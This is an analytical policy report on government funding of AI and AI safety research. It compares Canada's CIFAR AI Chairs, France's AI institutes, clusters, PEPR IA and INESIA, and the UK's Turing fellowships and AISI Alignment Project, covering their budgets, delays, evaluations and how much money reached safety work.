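No published evaluation of the scheme appears to exist. The Acceleration awards announced in 2020 ran for five years, so evaluators could now compare those fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed out. For now, the fellowships show how a government can write the terms of a person-based award, but not whether such awards produce better research than project grants.

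### Freedom and purpose in safety research

AI safety researchers need to be able to change direction more than most researchers do. Suppose a team won a three-year grant in January 2024 to study how chatbots respond to harmful requests. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, which raised the question of whether overseers could detect bad intentions by reading that reasoning. If the team had to meet its original milestones, it would have spent two more years on the older question. ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, changed the course of its safety programme. Holders of Canada's AI chairs also report that they value their flexibility.

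But researchers who are free to drop a stale safety question can also leave safety research altogether. A professor known for work on computer vision has students, collaborators and company partners in that field, and Myers and Tham's results suggest that a large unrestricted grant would make such a person slightly more inclined to continue the same work. Researchers can also move towards safety. Yarin Gal, one of the first Turing fellows, became research director in 2023 of the government taskforce that later became AISI. His fellowship project was already about safe and robust AI, though, so his case better supports choosing people with an interest in safety than funding AI stars in general.

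A simple calculation shows how much drift away from safety a funder can accept. Suppose a year of work on a current safety question is worth 1, and work on a project's original question is worth half as much after the second year. A five-year project that keeps to its plan is then worth 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.5. A researcher with complete freedom always works on a current question but spends only a share s of the time on safety, so five years of funding produces safety work worth 5s. Freedom is better only if s is above 70%.

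Someone who has worked on safety for years might well exceed that, but a general AI scheme would fall far short. If the five Turing titles represent the scheme's safety work, s is about 17% and the award is worth about 0.8.

The choice also depends on how long the research question will stay relevant. A mathematical question about whether a weak system can oversee a stronger one may matter as much in year five as in year one, so fixing the plan in advance would do no harm. But a plan to test particular models could be out of date before the team has hired anyone.

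### Designs between the two

A chair restricted to safety would let its holder choose the questions and methods but not leave the field. In the calculation above, such a chair is worth up to 5, more than either of the other options. The restriction is hard to write, however. If it specifies a method, such as interpretability, the holder cannot switch when that method stops working. If it requires only "trustworthy AI", almost any machine-learning researcher could comply without changing their research. A better condition would specify the harm the research should help to prevent and require the holder to explain once a year how the work bears on it.

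The funder also needs people who can judge that explanation. Halfway through the award, a small outside panel could read the holder's papers and ask whether they address a serious safety problem, rather than whether they match the original proposal. The panel should pass a chair-holder who tried something sensible and failed, but not one who has moved to commercial applications. In that case, the funder could end the award with enough notice to protect students and staff. The holder should also commit a minimum share of working time, as the Global fellows do.

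A funder that needs firmer control can give a project grant with permission to redirect. The agreement would fix the overall aim and the budget, but the team could change its experiments or models by sending the funder a short note. A change of aim would need the funder's approval, and the funder would have perhaps two weeks to answer. This is easy to add to an existing scheme and doesn't require the funder to identify star researchers. It suits teams with short track records because reviewers can still judge the original proposal.

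Paying in stages would limit the loss if a team chooses a poor new direction. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) reviews the economics of grant-making and recommends staged grants to promote productive use of the money. For example, a funder could give ten teams £200,000 each for a first stage, then another £800,000 each to the four with the most promising results. This would cost £5.2 million, compared with £10 million for funding all ten in full. However, frequent stages would bring back the pressure for quick results that HHMI tries to avoid. One decision point is probably enough for a three-year grant. A team that has ruled out a plausible approach should be able to continue with a better one.

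Fellowships for newcomers address a different problem, the small number of people with any record in AI safety. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships* (2025) offers a template. It invited established researchers from any field UKRI covers and asked them to show how they would use the time and flexibility to build AI skills. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* also planned 500,000 hours of processor time on public supercomputers for each fellow. UKRI had expected to appoint up to 12 fellows but appointed 17, which suggests that good candidates from outside AI were not scarce.

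The Pioneer fellows use AI to solve problems in their own disciplines. A safety version would instead have experts apply their disciplines to AI safety. For example, a cryptographer could work on how to verify what an AI system has done, or an expert on aviation accidents could study how developers investigate failures. Reviewers could judge each applicant's achievements in their own field and ask for a short plan for the first year. Success in one field only roughly predicts success in another, so the funder might start with a year's salary and a partner in an established safety group, then extend the award for those who have found a problem they can work on.

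## Running research chairs: Canada's programme

Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017 and put most of the strategy's initial budget into research chairs. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs cover AI in general, so a safety funder can learn more from how the programme runs than from its results.

### How a professor gets a chair

A university employs each chair-holder, and one of three national AI institutes hosts them: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR coordinates the programme and passes on the federal money. The university can be far from the institute. For example, Amii's chair-holders include professors at the University of British Columbia and at Carleton University in Ottawa.

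An institute nominates each professor and CIFAR approves the nomination, with no open call for applications. For the first chairs, in 2018, an international committee reviewed the nominations. Its members came from universities and from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook (Mann, 2018, *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*). CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists among them Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Reviewers from industry know the field well, but if a safety programme used them, employees of AI companies would help decide who gets paid to examine those companies' models.

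The federal department that pays for the programme lists four permitted uses of the money in its *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* (2022): graduate students' salaries and training, a salary supplement for the chair-holder, administrative costs such as travel, and minor equipment. At the one institute whose accounts the evaluation examined, 42% of the money went to students and 40% to salary supplements between January 2019 and March 2021. A supplement pays for additional research only if the professor would otherwise have left or done less.

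Most holders also receive other public money. Of the 51 who answered a question about this in ISED's survey, 43 had grants from the federal research councils. Some also work for companies. CIFAR's list of chairs shows affiliations with NVIDIA, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, although some entries are out of date. Canada Research Chairs, the general federal scheme, requires its holders to work full-time at the host institution. A joint post could give a safety researcher access to unreleased models but make them less independent.

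The chairs last five years and CIFAR can renew them. Six of the eleven chairs announced in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025) were renewals, as were 20 of the 42 in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026). Neither announcement gives the renewal criteria or says how many holders applied for renewal and were turned down, so it is hard to tell how demanding the review is. A funder that wants renewal to work as a test should publish both.

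### More chairs, smaller awards

The federal government gave CIFAR C$125 million in 2017, including C$86.5 million for chairs. CIFAR at first planned to appoint 50 people but had 105 by March 2021. The latest awards are smaller again.

| Stage | Money | Chairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the first phase (2018) | C$86.5m | 50 | C$1.73m |
| First cohort (December 2018) | C$30m | 29 | C$1.03m |
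| All chairs by March 2021 | C$86.5m | 105 | C$0.82m |
| Latest cohort (May 2026) | C$24m | 42 | C$0.57m |

The averages in the first and third rows are rough because they are based on the assumptions that chair-holders received the whole C$86.5 million and that it covered their full terms. The two cohorts are easier to compare. The average fell by 45% between them, before adjusting for inflation, although some of the drop may reflect a different mix of senior and junior professors.

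Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, reports that the latest chairs also run for five years, until 2031. Shorter terms therefore don't explain the fall, and the average award of about C$571,000 is worth about C$114,000 a year. If holders divide it as those at the institute ISED examined did, about C$48,000 a year goes to students, enough for one or two, and about C$46,000 to the professor. The average chair provides less than the minimum of US$100,000 a year in the American model described earlier, so it works best as an addition to other grants.

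The Canada Excellence Research Chairs, a separate federal scheme, is much closer to the star-researcher model and pays C$10 million over seven years, about twelve times as much per year as an AI chair. The AI programme still selects people for their record, and CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) calls them an "elite cohort", but it now spreads its money widely. If returns to research money diminish, as most of the studies discussed earlier suggest, Canada probably got more papers this way than it would have from 50 large chairs, but only if the later appointees were nearly as able as the first ones. Spreading money widely also would not help with research that needs a large team.

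The second phase of the strategy set aside C$443.8 million for the ten years from 2021. CIFAR received C$162.2 million of this for academic talent, and C$185 million went to commercialisation through the institutes and industry clusters. The C$24 million in May 2026 was the last of CIFAR's share.

The new national strategy of June 2026 will raise the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, puts the increase at about 70, which would make 213. Turnover could explain the difference, if the 70 are new appointments and some of them replace chairs who leave. CIFAR counted 126 chairs in 2024–25. The cohorts of December 2025 and May 2026 added 27 new people, but the total rose by only 17, so at least ten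 others must have left if CIFAR counted the same way each time.

Two hundred chairs would cost C$114 million for one five-year term at the May 2026 average, or C$207 million at the 2018 average. The funding level the government chooses will affect the programme as much as the number of chairs, because it determines whether a chair can pay for a research group or only supplement its funding.

### What the federal evaluations found

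Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) has evaluated the programme twice, each time with its own staff. The first evaluation covers April 2016 to March 2021. The second, *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), covers November 2020 to March 2025. Its cover is dated January 2025, but it contains results for the financial year that ended on 31 March 2025, so the evaluators must have finished it after that date. The cover date may be a mistake or the date they began.

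For the second evaluation, ISED reviewed documents and performance data, carried out four case studies, interviewed 38 people and surveyed chair-holders and companies. The table compares its main research results with the targets for March 2026. The last column gives a figure from around the start of the second phase.

| Measure | Target | Latest result | Around the start of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
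| Chairs | 135 | 129 (2023–24) | 105 (March 2021) |
| Graduates supervised by chairs, per year | 160 | 310 (2023–24) | 254 (2022–23) |
| Institutes' peer-reviewed publications, per year | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 | 880 (2020–21, chairs only) |
| Research teams at the institutes | 150 | 360 (2023–24) | 175 (2021–22) |

The programme comfortably exceeded three of the four targets, but those three were easy to meet. Chair-holders alone reported 880 publications in the last year of the first phase, so the institutes could have published a third less in the second phase and still met the target. The targets for graduates and teams were also below the figures in the last column. Only the target for the number of chairs required much growth, and a funder can meet that target just by appointing more chairs.

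Meeting even a demanding target would not show what effect the chairs had. The 129 chair-holders of 2023–24 supervised an average of 2.4 graduates each, or about 310 in total. Many would have supervised students anyway, since they were already professors with other grants in a popular field. If they would have produced two graduates each without the chairs, the programme added only about 52. To estimate the number actually added, ISED would need a comparison group, such as similar professors without chairs.

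National trends can't replace a comparison group either. Canada's share of the world's elite AI researchers fell while the number of chairs grew, but it might have fallen further without the chairs.

ISED asked 120 chair-holders what would have happened to their research without CIFAR's money. Of the 72 who replied, 42% said the research would not have happened, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. The 42% is about 30 people, so the share among all 120 could range from 25%, if none of the 48 who did not reply would have agreed, to 65%, if all of them would have.

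The larger problem is that the chair-holders were guessing, since a professor who received the money in 2021 doesn't know which other grants they would have won or which project they would have done instead. Chair-holders also have a reason to answer favourably, because the government may use the survey to decide whether to renew the programme. Jacob and Lefgren suggested that many applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant found money elsewhere, and Canadian chair-holders might have done the same without a chair.

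Recipients of other Canadian funding gave similar answers. In the same evaluation, 38% of the companies that led projects in the industry clusters said they would not have gone ahead without public funds. In the 2022 evaluation, 24% of researchers in CIFAR's older programmes, which cover subjects from genetics to cosmology, said their research would not have occurred. These answers may reflect real differences between the programmes, but nobody has checked them against what unfunded people did.

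The interviews have the same weakness. Six of the 38 interviewees managed the strategy for ISED, 14 were executives or board members of funded organisations, and the other 18 were chair-holders or members of the programme's committees. ISED acknowledges that it could not easily separate the strategy's effects from those of other federal AI programmes, so it asked stakeholders in more detail about the money's impact. This meant relying on the same group again.

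ISED's 2022 evaluation is more open about such problems. It relied on 31 interviews and survey replies from 52 chair-holders, and warns that interviewees who ran the programme or benefited from it may have been too positive. ISED also found unusually high values, double-counting and work from outside the reporting period in self-reported data from researchers in CIFAR's older programmes. Those researchers reported 11,741 major publications over five years, about 65% of them journal articles. A citation database search for 2015 to 2020 found 1,802 publications by 370 authors associated with CIFAR. The two counts cover different people and types of work, so error does not explain the whole gap, but ISED recommended checking future figures against outside data. The second evaluation describes no such check of the institutes' 1,164 to 1,402 publications.

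The evaluations are more reliable on how holders use a chair, because people can judge what they found useful much better than what would have happened without the chair. In the second survey, 85% named the flexibility to recruit researchers and students as a benefit, 77% named contact with other chair-holders, and only 44% named the quality of interactions at meetings. A safety funder that designs a chair could reasonably put freedom to hire ahead of an extensive programme of events.

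### How much of it is safety research

CIFAR does not sort its list of chairs by subject, so any count of safety researchers depends on the counter's judgement. At least six of the 143 chairs do some safety work in Canada's broad sense of the term. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, and David Duvenaud works on AI safety at the University of Toronto. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis direct CIFAR's safety research programme, and Wenhu Chen is on one of its teams, studying dialect bias. Mijung Park has a grant to make image-generating models safer.

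Six chairs are 4% of the total, but the real share is probably higher because many professors work on several subjects. Brooks describes two of the eleven chair-holders in the December 2025 cohort as working on fairness and ethics or on privacy and regulation. If that proportion held for the whole programme, 26 chair-holders, or 18%, would do research related to safety. That is close to the share among the UK's Turing fellows, but few of the 26 would study how to control highly capable systems.

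A government funding safety through a general programme like this would pay for between five and 24 chairs to get one whose holder works on safety. At the May 2026 average per chair, that is roughly C$3 million to C$14 million per safety researcher. The other chairs still serve the programme's purpose of supporting AI research as a whole, but their cost should not count as safety spending.

The flexible terms let people move into the field. Interviewees told ISED that five years of stable funding had allowed quick changes of direction, and gave AI safety as an example. ISED's second evaluation doesn't report how many chair-holders made this change or what they had worked on before, so it is unclear whether the freedom brought new people into safety or mainly helped those already interested.

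Small additional grants are a more direct way to draw chair-holders into safety research. Park's project was one of ten safety projects that CIFAR funded in June 2025, each with C$100,000 for one year. That is almost as much as an average chair from the latest cohort pays in a year, so a holder who takes on a safety project can nearly double their CIFAR funding for that year. A government with general AI chairs could use such grants to buy safety research from professors whose students and institute places it has already paid for. The risk is that these professors return to their earlier subjects when the year ends.

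Chair holders can also move in directions that worry safety researchers. In the same month that CIFAR renewed Duvenaud's chair, it renewed the chair of Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia. Hemmadi reports that Clune had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company valued at US$4 billion that is trying to build AI that improves itself. Both appointments fit the goals of a general AI programme, but a safety programme would need terms that distinguish between them.

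The nomination system also affects which subjects the chairs cover, because each institute nominates people who suit its own plans. Amii hosts 32 of the 42 chairs announced in May 2026. It has recently focused on recruiting researchers from outside computer science who bring AI to their own fields, and the new appointments include a biologist, a cognitive scientist and Blair Attard-Frost, a prominent voice in Canadian debates on AI policy. A government that wants more safety researchers from a programme like this has to reserve some chairs for them or persuade the institutes to make safety a recruitment priority.

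### Late computing and weak coordination

Because a chair pays only for minor equipment, holders depend on others for most of their computing. The second phase included C$40 million for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the national body for research computing, to build dedicated systems for AI researchers. The Alliance was supposed to finish the main steps by mid-2023, but it finished most of them one to two years late, some not until early 2025.

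The delay used up a large part of some chairs' terms. A professor appointed in April 2022 could have expected time on the new machines by June 2023, with almost four years of the term left. According to ISED's timetable, the allocation process ran 18 months late, which would leave little more than two years. In the meantime, the professor would have had to use Canada's general research computers or find computing elsewhere, just as large language models were increasing demand for it.

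Purchasing caused the longest delays, because many organisations were involved and equipment was scarce. The partners also took time to agree on how to share the processors. The institutes wanted access quickly, while the Alliance and ISED added steps to make the process fair across the country. Institute staff said nobody had explained these steps or the approval times clearly in advance. The Alliance spent none of the approximately C$0.6 million it had planned to spend in 2022–23, and C$1.2 million of the C$2.3 million planned for the following year.

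Another funder could avoid some of this by settling the rules for sharing processors before it asks for bids. It could also give each new chair-holder a budget for commercial cloud computing until the public machines are ready. This would cost more per hour of computing, but leaving a research team idle is also expensive. The Canadian government has since committed C$2 billion to AI computing, and ISED's interviewees wanted it to apply what they had learned from the smaller project.

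Coordination was weak beyond computing as well. The second phase funded eleven organisations: CIFAR, the three institutes, the Alliance, the national standards body and five industry clusters. Interviewees said having several smaller bodies allowed each to specialise and spread projects more evenly, but also duplicated some work and raised the cost of oversight. Contact between the programmes was mostly informal. CIFAR coordinates only research and talent, though some of those involved thought it was responsible for the whole system. ISED's first recommendation was to improve cooperation between the strategy's parts and with its other AI programmes.

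There was a similar gap in international cooperation on responsible AI. This work became much more important during the second phase, but the government had not budgeted for it, so CIFAR and its partner institutions paid for it themselves. ISED recommended that the government look at ways to fund it directly. A safety programme is likely to need such a budget from the start, because its researchers will often study models from companies in other countries.

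## Running university institutes: France's programme

France chose universities first and let them appoint the chair-holders, whereas Canada's institutes nominate professors one at a time. France's national AI strategy, which began in 2018, set up four interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA. It later dropped that label and named nine "IA Clusters". Like the Canadian chairs, they fund AI research in general.

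The best evidence comes from France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes, which is independent of the ministries in charge. Its April 2023 evaluation covered research and higher education, according to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023). The court's *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) updates that work and extends it to the rest of the strategy. The auditors examined about twenty organisations and interviewed about fifty people. Their evaluation is more independent than Canada's, where the department that pays for the chairs evaluated them itself. But key output figures come from Inria, the national computing research institute, which coordinates the strategy's research and originally ran one of the four institutes.

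### Four institutes and 43 other chairs

An international jury picked the four institutes in April 2019. The state signed agreements with them in the summer of 2020, and they did not start operating until 2021. They had 150 chairs: 48 in Paris, 47 on the Côte d'Azur, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. About 12 of the chairs (8%) were international. If that means recruits from abroad, the other 138 or so went to people who already worked in France.

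The Cour des comptes criticises the jury for giving more weight to the proposed projects than to the strength of the institutions behind them, which may be why the jury rejected major universities such as Paris-Saclay. The slow start also meant that some research plans risked being out of date before the institutes opened.

The auditors don't show that Paris-Saclay would have done better with the money. Judging institutions on their existing strength also favours large ones, and the jury's approach gave universities outside Paris a chance. The more serious problem is that a detailed research plan is a poor basis for an award that starts two years later. A safety funder that wants to support institutions could instead judge them on their staff, ability to hire and willingness to create permanent posts, then ask the winners for a research plan when the money arrives.

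France partly made up for the jury's omissions by creating 43 more AI chairs in 2020, mostly outside the four institutes. Universities, companies and local authorities shared the cost, and the defence innovation agency helped fund four of the chairs. Most of the chairs joined groups that were forming at Paris-Saclay, at Sorbonne University, and at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris with the business school HEC. All three groups later won cluster funding. A safety programme that backs a few institutions could reserve some chairs for good researchers elsewhere, which would also let it reconsider places its jury had turned down.

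France had 193 chairs in all, more than Canada has today. The French model concentrates money in a few institutions without relying on a small number of star researchers.

Inria estimates that the four institutes brought together more than 500 researchers in four years, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. They also signed over a hundred partnerships with companies. The auditors concluded in 2023 that prioritising research had kept France from falling behind, and that the institutes had begun to give AI an organised place in universities that had not treated it as a separate discipline.

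As in Canada, these figures don't show how much the money added. A professor who joins an institute counts as a researcher "brought together" even if their work stays the same. The doctoral students and postdocs are better evidence because the institutes paid for them. Nobody can say what each chair cost the state, since officials struggled to reconstruct the first phase's accounts. The auditors estimate that the state committed €588 million to AI research between 2018 and 2022, compared with the €445 million planned. It spent nothing on the higher-education part of the strategy, for which it had planned €128 million.

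### From four institutes to nine clusters

The second phase gave all the centres the same status, as the auditors had recommended in 2023, and added teaching to their task. ANR, the national research funding agency, ran the selection in two rounds, according to its *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt IA Cluster*. The four existing institutes went straight to a full application, while other candidates first had to pass a pre-selection based on letters of intent. An international panel assessed the full applications.

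| Cluster | Universities | First phase | State award | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Paris Sciences et Lettres | 3IA, 48 chairs | €75m | 33% |
| MIAI | Grenoble Alpes | 3IA, 31 chairs | €70m | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, HEC | Individual chairs | €70m | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne | Individual chairs | €35m | 42% |
| ENACT | Lorraine, Strasbourg | None | €30m | 48% |
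| DATAIA | Paris-Saclay | Individual chairs | €20m | 220% |
| ANITI | Toulouse | 3IA, 24 chairs | €20m | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Côte d'Azur | 3IA, 47 chairs | €20m | 222% |
| SequoIA | Rennes | None | €20m | 45% |

The three largest awards make up 60% of the €360 million. All four existing institutes won again, as might be expected since they skipped a stage, but two received the smallest award on offer. Funding differs widely even among these four. If each kept the same number of chairs and spent its whole award on them over five years, Grenoble would have about €450,000 a year per chair and Côte d'Azur about €85,000. The true figures are lower because the clusters also pay for teaching.

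Companies contributed much more than the 20% the call required, and only Toulouse's partners gave just the minimum. The two figures above 200% are so far from the rest that they may be misprints for about 22%. If they are, and if the percentages refer to the state's award, private money would still average 36%. The Cour des comptes takes the companies' contributions as a sign that the clusters meet a real demand.

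A co-funding rule would work against a safety programme, because a university that must find a private partner will tend to propose research that a company already wants. The partners may also have a stake in the findings. Meta, which develops AI models, contributes to two of the Paris clusters, and Huawei contributes to Grenoble's. A government could exempt safety work from the rule, or accept money only from companies that don't develop or sell the systems under study, such as insurers.

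The clusters' main numerical target is to raise the number of people they train in AI from 39,200 in 2023 to 101,600 a year by 2030. ANR planned to measure their first results in 2026, but no review of the clusters appears to be public yet. ANR's *Des Programmes d’investissements d’avenir (PIA) à France 2030* (2026), published in December, covers fifteen years of state investment in research, higher education and innovation as a whole.

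### Three years from announcement to money

The government announced the clusters in November 2021 and committed the first money in November 2024. ANR published the call for applications on 15 June 2023, 19 months after the announcement and 17 months before the commitment, so faster reviewing would have addressed less than half of the delay. The auditors say the money was committed two years after candidates submitted their bids, which is inconsistent with ANR's date.

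The Cour des comptes blames the delay on the complicated management of France 2030, the investment plan that pays for the clusters, and on a habit of waiting for politicians to confirm decisions at annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair. Any investment above €15 million also needs the prime minister's approval, which takes several months. Some of the time went on improving the bids, which officials sent back to applicants several times. Bridging money kept the four existing institutes running, but new applicants had to wait.

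A three-year delay between announcement and funding would badly damage a safety programme. A programme announced in November 2021 and first funded in November 2024 would have been planned a year before ChatGPT was released and started two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. To shorten the delay, a safety funder could ask ministers to approve the total budget and the rules once, then let an agency decide individual awards.

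During the wait, the government cut the clusters' budget from €450 million to €360 million and their term from seven years to five. The total fell by 20%, but annual funding rose by 12%, from €64 million to €72 million, so the clusters mainly lost time. A five-year award can fund only three yearly intakes of students on three-year doctorates, compared with five under a seven-year award. The auditors had warned in 2023 that the original institutes' four-year funding was already too short, for example compared with that of their German equivalents. They add that the cuts disrupted the selection and made the projects less ambitious.

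The short term also affects who the clusters can employ. Their money goes mostly on temporary contracts and hourly paid teaching, which makes it hard for a university to build a lasting degree course or research group, especially when companies pay AI specialists far more. In response, the government announced a €40 million scheme in May 2024, AI Faculty France, that would fund chairs only where the university created permanent posts. It postponed the scheme to the strategy's third phase before committing any money.

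That condition is worth copying. A government that funds a safety chair for five years could ask the university to promise a permanent post at the end. The university would risk paying for a specialist in a method that the field had since abandoned. It would be more likely to agree if the post were in computer science or law, with safety as the holder's initial research field.

The government paid out money for computing much faster than money for the clusters. It announced an extension of Jean Zay, the national supercomputer for AI research, in June 2023 and committed €40 million that December. By June 2025 it had paid nearly all of that sum, while the clusters had received only €61 million of their €360 million. The state was enlarging a machine that one research body already ran, so it did not have to choose between universities or wait for them to hire. The extension more than tripled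 the machine's power without interrupting its work, but researchers still ask for more than five times the computing time available.

### Indicators that officials stopped tracking

Officials gradually stopped tracking the first phase's indicators and did not replace them. In 2023 the auditors recommended that everyone involved agree on goals and ways to measure them, but this happened only in 2024. The government launched the second phase without evaluating the first.

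Two of the new indicators cover research and higher education: how many people earn a degree or certificate in AI through the strategy, and where France stands in world rankings. Officials update the indicators once a year, mostly for public communication. The national coordinator preferred to consult senior experts, because indicators might quickly go out of date. Relying on experts is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it leaves little evidence for judging later whether the spending achieved its aims.

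Rankings are particularly weak evidence. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the *Global AI Index* between September 2024 and September 2025, but the clusters can explain very little of this because the state first committed money to them two months after the earlier ranking. A funder would learn more from a record of each chair-holder's subject, staff and previous funding, kept from the first day.

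### PEPR IA: nine projects and more than 50 teams

France also funds AI research through a national programme, PEPR IA, which has €73 million over six years. Three national research bodies run it together: Inria, CNRS (general research) and CEA (energy and technology). It launched on 25 March 2024, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). Its nine projects involve more than 50 teams and cover energy-efficient and embedded AI, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematics behind AI.

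The programme spreads its money more widely than the clusters do, but it is quite different from an open call for small grants. The Cour des comptes' *Les agences de programmes* (2025) explains that PEPRs are a tool for directed research, in which the state picks a priority and usually puts a national research body in charge. The 47 PEPRs share €3 billion. In PEPR IA, the average project gets about €8 million. With 50 teams, the programme would give each about €240,000 a year, enough for a small group.

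Early results for PEPR IA look modest beside those of the institutes.

| | Four 3IA institutes | PEPR IA |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Four years | Less than two years |
| Researchers | More than 500 | 150 |
| Students and postdocs | Nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs | 150 new doctoral students |
| Papers | No figure reported | Nearly 90 accepted at conferences, two thirds of them at leading ones |
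| People trained | More than 13,000 a year | No figure reported |

These numbers are not enough to determine which way of funding works better. The institutes had been running for longer and were also responsible for teaching and links with companies. PEPR IA exists to produce research, but papers are the only result without a comparable figure for the institutes. Even with that figure, dividing the budgets by the number of papers would be misleading, because a new programme has yet to finish most of the work that will lead to its papers.

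The headcounts are also hard to compare, because they don't show how much time researchers gave to either scheme, and one person can belong to both. A professor in Grenoble might hold a chair at the local institute, lead a PEPR IA team and supervise two students, one paid by each scheme. Both schemes would count the professor, and each would depend partly on the other's money.

### A wide consultation that missed generative AI

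Officials began designing PEPR IA in late 2021 and consulted many scientists, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority. ChatGPT appeared a year later. By the time the programme started in 2024, generative AI was the centre of the field and a main concern of safety researchers.

French researchers already knew about language models. The BigScience project in France had produced Bloom, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. But the consultation seems to have favoured fields in which established groups already had something to gain. The Cour des comptes notes that the programme catered for several research communities, and that it chose embedded and energy-efficient AI partly because CEA and French industry were strong there. A consultation on AI safety could go wrong in the same way. If most of the people consulted work on bias or the reliability of industrial software, they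 will probably recommend more work on both, and few will argue for studying a problem that hardly anyone works on yet.

The government responded by creating new schemes for generative AI in 2023 instead of rewriting PEPR IA. The main one, a €58 million call for openly shared models and data, took a year to commit its money and had paid out €9 million by June 2025. Holding back part of the original budget would have been quicker. PEPR IA may still have some room, because it had not committed €11.5 million of its €73 million by that date and it calls the current projects its "first nine". A safety programme could leave a fifth of its budget unassigned and decide each year what to spend it on.

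### How much reached safety research

None of the nine clusters lists AI safety among its specialities. The closest specialities are law, society and ethics at Sorbonne; cybersecurity at Rennes; and human-AI interaction at Lorraine and Strasbourg. Trustworthy AI is one of the themes for chairs with industrial partners, so some chair-holders probably do relevant work, but there seems to be no public count of them.

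PEPR IA is more clearly connected to safety. CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* lists safer AI among the programme's aims, and the programme's designers chose trust as a theme partly to limit the risk of AI running out of control. If the three themes share the money equally, about €24 million goes to trustworthy and distributed AI. Less than that would go to safety, because distributed AI, which spreads computation or data over many machines, is often just an engineering problem.

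The first phase also funded work to make AI reliable enough for critical industrial systems. One project, Confiance.ai, released more than a hundred software components for this purpose. Such tools can prevent accidents in a factory or an aircraft, but they were not designed to control highly capable general-purpose models. The Cour des comptes found that the effort slowed when its coordinators left, and that officials did not track its money and results well.

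France's dedicated safety body is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government set up in early 2025. It has no legal identity of its own and brings together staff from the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

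INESIA does research inside the state. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, from December 2026, describes four lines of work: whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, what AI agents can do, what sensitive biological and chemical knowledge models can reveal, and how models respond to competing narratives in public debate. For 2027, INESIA plans better testing methods, more expertise in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and closer work with similar institutes abroad. All of this is evaluation, not alignment research. Civil servants may handle findings that bear on national security more easily than university teams, but INESIA does little to build a safety research community outside government.

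France opened INESIA quickly by borrowing staff from existing organisations, but funding was slower. The state planned €36 million for INESIA's field, roughly 3% of the second phase's €1,055 million. By 30 June 2025 it had committed none of this money and had not chosen an agency to manage it. INESIA's lack of a legal identity may have contributed to the delay, since another body has to receive and spend the money.

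In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme to fund outside research on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The money comes from France 2030, as does INESIA's, so the €13.5 million may be part of the €36 million, and adding them could count the same money twice.

INESIA's planned budget and a third of PEPR IA's come to about €60 million, or less than 6% of the second phase. This figure excludes any safety work in the clusters, but includes money the state had not committed and research only loosely about safety. The share may change, because the government announced another €655 million for AI in June 2026. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the money would support infrastructure,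 computing, research and companies, but it did not name an amount for safety.

The clusters could quickly spend some of this money on safety because they already have the students, the administrators and the contracts with the state that took three years to arrange. Reserving a tenth of their €360 million for safety chairs would have provided €36 million, as much as the entire plan for INESIA. The chairs would need a tight definition of safety and an exemption from the co-funding rule.

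## Running an open call for safety grants in the UK and Canada

The UK and Canada award grants through these open calls specifically for AI safety research, unlike the Canadian and French chairs, so the grants provide more direct evidence about how to fund it.

The largest call is the Alignment Project, which AISI opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. That was more than the field's largest charitable funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had given for technical alignment and oversight the year before, which was about $12 million (£9 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

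### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants two questions: how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try to. Researchers in any country could propose theory, experiments or policy studies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, gives a reason for this breadth in *Reflections on AISI*. He thinks safety teams inside companies use a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that no single approach to alignment is very likely to work.

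*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), limited the first application to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their team's five most relevant earlier outputs. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which kept most doctoral students from leading a bid. AISI offered to find hosts for independent researchers.

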